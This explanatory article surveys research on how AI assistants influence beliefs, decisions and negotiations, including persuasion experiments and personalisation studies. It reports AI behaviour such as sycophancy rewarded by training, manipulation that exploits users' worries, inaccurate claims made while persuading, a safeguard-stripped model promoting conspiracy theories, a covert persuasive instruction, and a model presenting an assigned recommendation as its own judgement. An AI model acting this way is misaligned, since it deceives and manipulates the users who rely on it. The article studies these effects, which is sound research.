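# How AI assistants influence communication, negotiation, coordination and people's goals

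## What assistants do and how their influence is measured

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer system that uses a language model to converse with users, draft text or give advice. People consult assistants about job searches, money, medical worries and legal trouble, so the replies can affect what they believe, what they say to one another, the deals they make and perhaps what they want out of life. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study led from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected assistants to change how people "communicate, coordinate and negotiate with one another", and expected people to turn to them when choosing life goals.

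Any such effect could reach a very large number of people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rocha (2026) reports in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, tied that number to ChatGPT in particular. If an assistant with that many users changed the mind of one in a thousand, it would affect 1.2 million people.

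### Four routes of influence

Suppose a hospital in another city offers a nurse a job at $80,000 a year. She describes the offer to an assistant and asks what she should do. The assistant influences her by argument when it recommends the move, citing the pay, the hospital's reputation and the chance of promotion. It doesn't mention the cost of housing or the distance from her parents, so it also influences her by selecting which considerations to raise. She then asks it to write her reply to the hospital. The draft is warmer and more eager than anything she would have written, and she sends it unchanged, so the assistant has supplied her words. Finally, she lets it act for her by exchanging emails with the recruiter until the two agree on a salary.

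She can resist some of these influences more easily than others. She can dispute an argument she reads, but she won't notice an omission unless she already knows what is missing. When the assistant supplies her words, the recruiter reads them too and may think the eagerness is hers. When the assistant acts alone, she may see only the result.

Communication researchers classify what assistants do in a similar way. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) uses a typology from Sundar and Lee, in which a "Converser" takes part in a dialogue and a "Co-Author" helps a person write to someone else. For mass audiences, a "Curator" ranks or filters content and a "Creator" produces it. The paper notes that a system that carries out a whole task can move through several of these roles. The typology has no separate role for selecting content in a private chat, though this is much like a Curator's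 work done for one reader.

The third route is usually called AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined it in 2020 as communication between people in which a computer program works on one person's behalf by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages to accomplish communication or interpersonal goals" (quoted in Hagedorn and Klinger, *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, 2026). The term covers both a tool that softens an angry sentence and one that writes the entire letter. Early systems did little more than offer short replies to incoming emails, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), while language models write long messages fitted to the exchange so far. Because the definition requires people at both ends, it fits less well when two assistants bargain and no human reads the messages.

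How developers train assistants affects all four routes. They first train a language model on a huge body of text, then adjust it using human feedback. A common method is to collect people's judgements of which reply is better, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores as the reward in further training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now also use examples generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but that human feedback remains central. People often approve of agreement and praise, so training on their approval can reward a flattering reply over an accurate one. This can produce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. Most of the data also record what people liked at the time, which may differ from what serves them later. In principle, such a reward could even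 favour an assistant that changes what its user wants.

If the nurse mentions that she is leaning towards the job, a sycophantic assistant may give her more reasons to take it without flattering her. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured this by comparing how often a chatbot raised a given argument when the argument supported the user's leaning and when it went against that leaning. They rated agreement and flattery separately.

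### What an assistant can change

"Influence" is too vague to measure in an experiment, so researchers have to pick a specific outcome, and the outcomes they pick are quite different in kind.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What a person takes to be true | Housing costs about the same in the new city |
| Attitude | How far a person favours or opposes a particular thing | How much she likes this offer |
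| Value priority | The weight of one broad value relative to others in a judgement | Advancement against closeness to family |
| Goal | An outcome a person tries to bring about over time | Running a department within ten years |
| Decision | The option a person settles on | To accept |
| Action | What the person then does | Signing the contract and moving |

A change in one row doesn't always lead to a change in the next. The nurse may learn that housing is more expensive than she thought and still like the offer, because the pay covers it. She may like the offer more after the conversation and still decline, because her partner cannot move. Her decision can also change while her goal stays the same. If she learns that the department is about to close, she may turn the job down because it no longer serves that goal.

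Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the person that the land is degraded scrub when it actually shelters endangered species. The person might instead know the facts but, under pressure, rank economic need above the environment, against their own values. Or the person might keep accurate beliefs and their own values but, short of time, have the assistant write a public comment that fails to express their views. A questionnaire about beliefs and values would not detect this last problem, even though the council would have received the wrong message.

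It matters whether researchers ask people what they would do or watch them do it. Hagedorn and Klinger did both in their study of a tool that recommends a more positive or more negative tone for negotiation messages. They asked users how useful they found the tool and whether they would use it, and checked whether users revised their messages as it recommended. The second measure matters because the recipient sees a difference only if the user accepts the suggestion. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly complain that much research on sycophancy has examined beliefs and attitudes. They recorded choices instead, in tasks such as allocating a portfolio or giving money to another person.

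Goals are probably the hardest outcome to measure. A person's goals become apparent over months, in what they keep working at, so their answer to a question at the end of a ten-minute chat may reflect little more than a passing attitude.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is an attempt to change what someone believes, favours or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The two overlap, since a persuasive message can deceive people. Gabriel and colleagues therefore use a narrower term, rational persuasion, for influence that appeals to a person's capacity to reason. An assistant that recommends exercise because it is good for the heart would be using rational persuasion. An assistant that plays on a user's worries about their body to keep them exercising and using the app would be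 manipulating them.

Most real cases are less clear-cut. Suppose the nurse's assistant gives her six true and relevant reasons to take the job, and none of the reasons to refuse. This is defensible in that she is using her judgement on real considerations and could ask for the other side, and human advocates argue like this every day. But she may take the list for a balanced survey, which would be a false belief even though everything on the list is true.

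Whether the influence is acceptable seems to depend a good deal on what she has reason to expect. People expect a recruiter to leave out the drawbacks, and sensible listeners allow for that, but she came to the assistant for advice. Gabriel and colleagues count such expectations among the factors that affect whether influence is acceptable, along with how visible the influence is and who gains from it. They also argue that openness about a system's aims supports rational persuasion only when it is complete. Their example is a fitness assistant that truthfully claims to promote health but does not disclose that it also maximises the time people spend with it. This standard is demanding, and many human advisers would not meet it.

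An assistant can also mislead someone without anyone intending it, because language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. For example, the assistant might tell the nurse that $80,000 is well above the local average for nurses when it is below, and she might reason carefully from this and accept. If deception requires an intention to create a false belief, it is doubtful that anyone has deceived her. Gabriel and colleagues are still reluctant to call argument from false reasons rational persuasion, because the listener is weighing something that only looks like a reason. Sycophancy makes such cases harder to classify, because if training has rewarded pleasing falsehoods, the error is not entirely accidental, even though no one planned it.

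Even honest argument can be open to objection. Some choices, such as choosing a career or becoming a parent, change the preferences of the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these choices transformative. Akhlaghi, whose argument Gabriel and colleagues discuss, argues that even sound reasoning can wrong someone facing such a choice by interfering with their right to discover for themselves who they will become. If Akhlaghi is right, an assistant could overstep without manipulating anyone. This view is open to doubt, since people facing large decisions often badly want advice.

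When an experiment finds a shift in attitudes, researchers still have to examine the messages to determine which kind of influence produced it.

### How experiments isolate an effect

To measure the effects of assistants, researchers randomly assign some people to receive a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, and others to a control group that does not receive it. In a large enough sample, the two groups will be alike on average in age, opinions and everything else, so a later difference between them is evidence of the treatment's effect. Simply comparing people who use assistants with people who do not is a poor way to measure these effects, because those groups differ from the start.

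The choice of control group determines which effect a study measures. Conlon and Schwardmann had each of 1,500 participants work through ten decisions drawn from a set of thirty. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, and then made the decision. Comparing the ordinary chatbot with no chat shows the effect of access to AI advice, while comparing the two chatbots isolates the effect of the extra sycophancy. A study with only a sycophantic and an anti-sycophantic assistant could not show whether people would have been better off without either.

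Averages can also hide an effect. Suppose half the participants plan to give $40 to charity and half plan to give $60, and an assistant pushes everyone further the way they were leaning, to $30 and $70. The average gift is still $50, but the gap between the two groups has doubled from $20 to $40. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured the gap between people with opposite leanings.

Researchers report effects in two main units. They use percentage points for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as signing up for a savings plan. If 30% of one group and 36% of another sign up, the difference is 6 percentage points. It can also be reported as a 20% increase, which sounds larger. For outcomes on a scale, researchers often use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. If the answers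 follow a bell curve, that shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. SDs let readers compare studies that used different scales, but they depend on how much people in each study differ. In a group with an SD of 10, the same 5-point shift would be 0.5 SD.

Outside the laboratory, a treatment often doesn't reach everyone assigned to receive it. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 employees, researchers randomly give 500 of them access to an assistant that recommends a savings plan, and the other 500 get nothing. Only 200 of the 500 with access open the chat.

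- In the control group, 150 of 500 sign up, or 30%.
- In the group with access, 180 of 500 sign up, or 36%. They consist of 110 of the 200 who opened the chat and 70 of the 300 who did not.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not they received it. Here it is 36% minus 30%, or 6 percentage points. An employer deciding whether to offer the assistant would want this figure.

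People who opened a chat about savings were probably keener on saving already, so the 32-point difference between those who chatted (55% signed up) and those who had access but ignored it (about 23%) would overstate the chat's effect. If access made no difference to those who never opened the chat, the whole 6-point gain came from the 40% who did, and the average effect on them was 6 divided by 0.4, or 15 points. A headline figure from this trial could be 6, 15 or 32 points, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it comes from.

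### The terms of a bargain

When the nurse hands her salary negotiation over to an assistant, she becomes the principal, the person on whose behalf the assistant acts. An assistant that acts without asking for approval of each step is a delegate. Real products can be delegates for some actions and not for others. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, which keep working towards a user's goals after the user has left the chat but ask for approval before sensitive actions.

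In a simple negotiation over a used bicycle, the seller will accept no less than $40 and the buyer will pay no more than $70. These limits are their reservation prices, which each side normally keeps private. At a price of $50, the seller gets $10 more than the minimum and the buyer pays $20 less than the maximum. These gains add up to $30, as they would at any other price between the limits. This total is the joint surplus, the gain that a deal creates for all parties compared with no deal.

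An assistant could therefore get its principal a larger share of the $30, by pressing harder or by working out the other side's limit. It could also reduce that share by revealing its principal's limit, because a seller who learns that the buyer would go to $70 has little reason to settle for $50. Sometimes it can increase the total. If home delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4, including it raises the joint surplus to $36. A delegate told only to get the highest price might hold out for $75. Then there would be no sale, and both people would lose the whole gain.

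## How persuasive conversational AI is under test conditions

Of the four routes, argument is the easiest to study in an experiment, because researchers can tell a model to argue for a position and then measure how far people move towards it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their experiments included 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and produced about 91,000 persuasive conversations. *Science* published the results in December 2025.

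### The standard experiment

Most studies of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

1. A participant rates their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 and writes a few lines explaining the rating.
2. The researchers assign the participant at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group.
3. In the conversation, a model argues by text for a position that the researchers chose in advance. In the *Levers* experiments, participants had to stay for two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. They stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes.
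4. The participant rates the same statement again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, allowing for where each person started.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the treated group ends at 61 while the control group ends at 52. The effect is 9 points. Researchers usually call these percentage points, but here they are steps on an agreement scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. The same effect could occur if everyone moved a little or if a few people moved a lot.

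Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking with it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it moved people 2.9 points further, or 41% more.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the user, to find out what raises or lowers the effect.

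| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method on commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
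| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in the further training that OpenAI had given them. This difference in training affected persuasion by more than the 3.2 points that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add if the trend for size continued. Larger models were more persuasive among those that the researchers trained identically. Among commercial models, which differ in ways that outsiders can't see, they found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

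For the method in the third and fourth rows, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive model and avoid whatever safeguards the large companies use. A second method, training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, made no detectable difference.

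The instructions drew on eight strategies, several of them from research on political campaigning. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Some strategies did worse than that simple instruction, including tying the argument to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing. The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and information density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across conditions.

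Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The effect reached 15.9 points in the conditions that the researchers expected to be most persuasive. In those conditions, the models made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

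The falsehoods probably didn't make the AI more persuasive in this case. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may start to run out of true ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

An effect of 9 or 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same kind of chat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in four experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people exchanged messages with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, and the researchers tried hard to help the human persuaders succeed.

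| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | A week's notice; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; the same prizes; about £8 extra per conversation | Four days' notice; 13 conversations in a qualifying tournament | 7.2 |
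| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 extra per conversation | Three weeks' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £10 extra per conversation | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | An instruction to supply information | About 13 |

The selected laypeople came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues by voting on which positions they expected to argue best, AI beat them by 4.6 points.

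The coaching tool let the debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their old conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, a change small enough to be due to chance. Their gap with the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

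Even the most persuasive individuals don't seem to have been more persuasive than AI. The researchers estimated each person's effect separately, counting the debaters once before coaching and once after, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than AI's. AI was also better at getting people to switch sides. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans.

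Attitudes are easy to change on a questionnaire, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, increased it by about 21 pence. The researchers had changed the AI's instructions for this task, telling it to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Earlier work had found that dense political argument is relatively poor at getting people to act, so the most effective way to change attitudes may not be the most effective way to change behaviour.

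### Belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test in one respect, because many psychologists had expected believers to resist evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory in their own words and give their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons, and participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20%.

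Later trials have found reductions too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review in which the average reduction across nine trials was 0.45 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 33rd percentile.

Most believers become less sure of the theory without giving it up. In one of two experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100, while a control group that chatted about other subjects moved by 1.4 points. Among those who had leaned towards believing, 23% ended up leaning against, which is a lot for one conversation.

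The same technique can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o complied just as readily and was about as effective, but a later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

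Telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect when promoting conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but made little difference when it was debunking them. This seems to conflict with the *Levers* result, in which made-up information added nothing. A likely explanation is that plenty of true facts support an ordinary policy position, so a model gains little by inventing more. Fact-checking classed 91% of the conspiracy claims as false, so a model arguing for them has far fewer true facts to use.

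The damage was reversible, at least in the short run. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had a second AI rebut its false claims. Among participants who had talked to the version without safeguards, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level.

### Why AI is more persuasive

The leading explanation is that AI delivers more information, faster. In their first experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the elite debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and sent them almost at once. So the researchers added a version of the AI limited to human length and speed, which sent messages of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. The AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from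 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

People talked with the slowed AI for about as many exchanges as with the fast one, so conversation length can't explain the difference. AI also doesn't appear to be much better than the best-prepared humans at wording or psychology, since it tied with them when both had the same space and time.

The test shows less clearly why volume and speed matter, because the limit changed several things at once. Claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, but readers also had longer to think between messages. They reported feeling less understood and enjoying the exchange less, although their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. The evidence that the number of claims itself matters is mostly correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation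 in persuasive effect, but groups that make more claims probably differ in other ways.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this more directly by changing one feature of the conspiracy conversations at a time. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. When they told it to be brief, it used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but the fall in belief was no smaller (13.8 points). A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole dialogue.

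This result fits poorly with the idea that AI persuades through the sheer number of claims it makes. The brief version made 8.5 fewer claims per conversation. At the *Levers* rate of 0.3 points per claim, its effect should have been about 2.6 points weaker, but the interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and measured different things. Still, for conspiracy beliefs, answering the right point seems to matter more than making many claims.

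The two sets of results may be compatible. The believers had already typed out their reasons, so the model could address them directly. In a policy conversation, a persuader has less idea of which argument will move a given person, and someone who makes 37 claims is more likely to include it than someone who makes 12. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as one possibility. Another is that every claim adds a little, and a third is that people treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. The third is the most worrying, since it would mean that the number of claims partly bypasses people's judgement. Some evidence fits it. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect lies from a persuader with a larger share of inaccurate claims, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

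AI can persuade people without their deferring to it as neutral or expert. The people in the contest with human experts didn't know what they were talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the debunking still worked when people thought the AI was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) even conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. Trust in AI may still help a little. Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled three experiments and found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, though the effect was still 10.7 points among people with low trust.

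Another possibility is that fast, long messages leave people no time to think of objections. If so, the effects might fade unusually quickly, because attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

### How long the effects last

These effects fade, but no faster for AI than for humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When people had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, the researchers found no remaining effect from either AI or the canvassers.

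More of the effect remains after shorter periods. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was still present after a month. In the original conspiracy trials, the effect had not declined substantially after two months. Perhaps people retain a specific rebuttal more easily than a general shift in political opinion, which news and friends keep weakening. Nobody has yet reported whether the conspiracy results last for ten months.

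A common worry about these studies is that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. That is less likely to explain the part of the effect that lasts, because few people would keep doing it for most of a year, on a survey they didn't expect. But most of the immediate effect has faded by then, and some of what faded could have come from participants trying to please the researchers.

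### From paid text chats to everyday life

AI has beaten champion debaters in experiments, but this doesn't show that it would win any argument with anyone, partly because of how the researchers got people to listen. They paid participants about £12 an hour and assigned the topic, and a typical policy conversation in the contest with experts lasted 14 minutes. A campaign can't count on any of these conditions. People who use an assistant to plan a holiday may never mention tax policy, and Velez and colleagues found a far smaller effect over eight weeks of ordinary use, when a chatbot had to wait for a natural opening.

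Written chat also gives the AI an advantage because people write slowly. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds come to about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. Most people speak several times faster, and an AI speaking aloud can't usefully go much faster than a person because the listener has to follow. The chat rules slowed the humans further. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A spoken contest might therefore be much closer. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point to studies in which video made political messages only a little more persuasive and attentive listening made no difference, so humans may not gain much from being seen and heard.

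Each participant also heard from only one persuader, with no opponent to respond, and the researchers compared the results afterwards. In an election or a courtroom, the other side replies, and the conspiracy experiments show how much of a persuader's effect one reply can undo. If both sides have a strong AI, AI's advantage over human persuaders may matter less than which side reaches people at all.

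Finally, the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they were trying to convince. A friend or family doctor starts with more trust than a stranger does, so AI might not be more persuasive than they are. But an assistant that someone has consulted every day for a year is also familiar, and it could be more persuasive than the chatbots in these experiments.

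## What personalisation and everyday use change

In most persuasion experiments, people talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, for about ten minutes. These experiments could understate an assistant's influence, because people who use one for months may come to trust it, and it can store facts about them and return to a subject many times. They could also overstate it, because the researchers choose the topic and pay people to stay in the conversation.

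In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. A study that pays people to have a conversation on a set topic guarantees that they receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees no evidence of AI persuasion outside such studies, even though the best models out-argue experts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) suggests that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence.

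### How developers personalise an assistant

An assistant's software usually personalises its replies by adding text about the user to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation and that users normally don't see. The language model itself stays the same, but it writes a reply that fits both the question and the added text.

That text can come from stored memories. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved what users told it to remember, such as a trip to Singapore in July, and these notes went out of date. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also written notes based on past chats since April 2025. The 2026 version updates the notes as time passes, so that after July the note records that the user went to Singapore. In one of the company's examples, a user asks what to buy for underwater flash photography. With memory,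 ChatGPT recommends a product that fits the user's camera instead of giving a general checklist. Users can read and correct a summary of the notes, and OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes separate settings for saved details and past chats.

The added text can also be a profile that the developer compiles from other information, such as a questionnaire about the user's age, job and personality.

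A third method trains the model further on users' choices between pairs of replies. The developer also fits the model to each user by training a short set of numbers, which the system places before that user's messages. The numbers capture patterns in what the person liked, but nobody can read them as a description.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person chatted with four versions of a model without knowing which was which, and rated each from 0 to 100.

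| Version | Rating compared with the standard model (points) |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's past ratings and fitted to the user's own | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's past ratings | +4.3 |
| Standard model with a profile of the user in the prompt | −3.6 |

Fitting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points to the gain from training it on what people in general liked. The profile did badly largely because it led to shorter replies, and the models were fairly small open ones, so the result doesn't show that memory makes ChatGPT worse. Training on ratings also made replies more sycophantic and more like a friend's, by about half a point on ten-point scales, and people tended to rate such replies higher. But the study measured which replies people liked, and those may not be the ones that change their minds.

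### Personal style and personal context

In the *Levers* experiments on political issues, personalisation added only 0.4 points to a model's persuasive effect. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found a larger effect in financial advice and distinguished two kinds of personalisation. An assistant can adapt its style, for example by writing more enthusiastically to an extravert. It can also adapt its argument to the user's context, such as their job, income, age and values.

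The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers had picked them so that any order was defensible. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for one of the six possible orders. The researchers had assigned that order in advance, regardless of the participant's choice, but GPT-5.4 presented it as its own judgement. After the conversation, participants ranked the companies again.

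The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a personalised style and the other half to a plain one. They separately randomised whether the arguments used personal context, which meant that every reply had to connect the argument to at least one fact about the person's life. For example, a reply might tell someone in their thirties that they have decades to wait for a new drug to pay off. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments followed the same rules in every group.

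Personal context made people more likely to change their ranking (59.2% did, compared with 35.0% without it). It also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (95% interval for the odds ratio: 1.23 to 3.38). Personal style had no reliable effect. With a matched style, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

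People who received the personal arguments didn't rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than the others did. They did recognise that the advice drew on their circumstances, and they rated the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.46 for the others. Evidently, the AI still influenced people who noticed its influence. People who began further from the AI's ranking even moved more towards it while judging it less correct. A company that monitors only user satisfaction could therefore miss this kind of influence.

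The effect of personal context may be narrower than it looks from those percentages. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, and the AI widened the gap between its top and bottom choices by about 27 points whether or not it used personal context. So personal context seems to have changed the order of close options without making people keener on the AI's favourite. No one had money at stake, and everyone decided straight after a single conversation. The style treatment was also harder to notice than the context treatment, so a stronger style treatment might have more effect.

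Personal context mattered here, although personalisation did very little in politics. One likely reason is that age and income are relevant to how a person should invest, so mentioning them gives the person an extra reason for the choice. Age is much less useful for predicting which argument on tax policy will persuade someone. The choice was also deliberately close, so a small influence could reverse it.

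### What changes over repeated conversations

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, looked at familiarity as well as personalisation. They had 992 people seek relationship advice from an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The daily topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. Beforehand, everyone had filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

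- The control version carried nothing over from one day to the next.
- The memory version received a summary of all the earlier conversations, updated after each day.
- The survey version received a profile that a language model had written from the questionnaire.

Most of the changes occurred in all three groups. Over the five days, people felt closer to the assistant, found it more competent and useful, reported deeper conversations and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness ratings averaged about 4.2 and rose by about 0.15 points per session, and neither kind of personalisation made them rise faster. Both personalised groups rated their assistant as far more personalised than the control group did, so a failure to notice the personalisation doesn't explain this result.

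Repeated use therefore appears to affect how people feel about an assistant more than personalisation does. But the study had no group that did not use AI, and the topic changed every day, so some of the rise could have come from the topics or from people getting used to the routine.

Personalisation itself had mixed effects. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the assistant's advice, though the gap later narrowed. The researchers suggest that people may resist an assistant that seems to know them too soon. This can't fully explain the result, because the memory version had nothing to draw on in that session. Both personalised versions also had extra instructions on how to tailor replies, which may have made their advice less appealing.

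People also seemed to disclose more when the assistant had memory. The number of personal details in their messages grew about 60% faster per session with the memory version than with the control version, although they did not report revealing more. If memory does have this effect, an assistant with memory may gradually collect the kind of information that made arguments more effective in the stock experiment.

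The researchers also asked participants how comfortable they were seeking advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert. By the end, they were most comfortable with the chatbot. Participants in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people. The survey group showed no such fall for friends or experts, though it differed clearly from the control group only for experts. The researchers guess that an assistant working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. The fall in comfort comes from a before-and-after comparison. If it is real, it could indirectly add to an assistant's influence, because someone who consults fewer people is less likely to hear a second opinion.

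None of these assistants was trying to change anyone's views. The study shows that trust and closeness can grow within a week, but it does not show how much more persuasive they make an assistant.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues tested that in ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, much like the commercial ones, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants used the new one for tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

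- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with a hidden persuasive instruction for eight weeks.
- The control group (1,106) used the unmodified assistant.
- The overt group (632) also used the unmodified assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. The assistant argued against each person's initial position. If the person had been neutral, the researchers picked the assistant's side at random.

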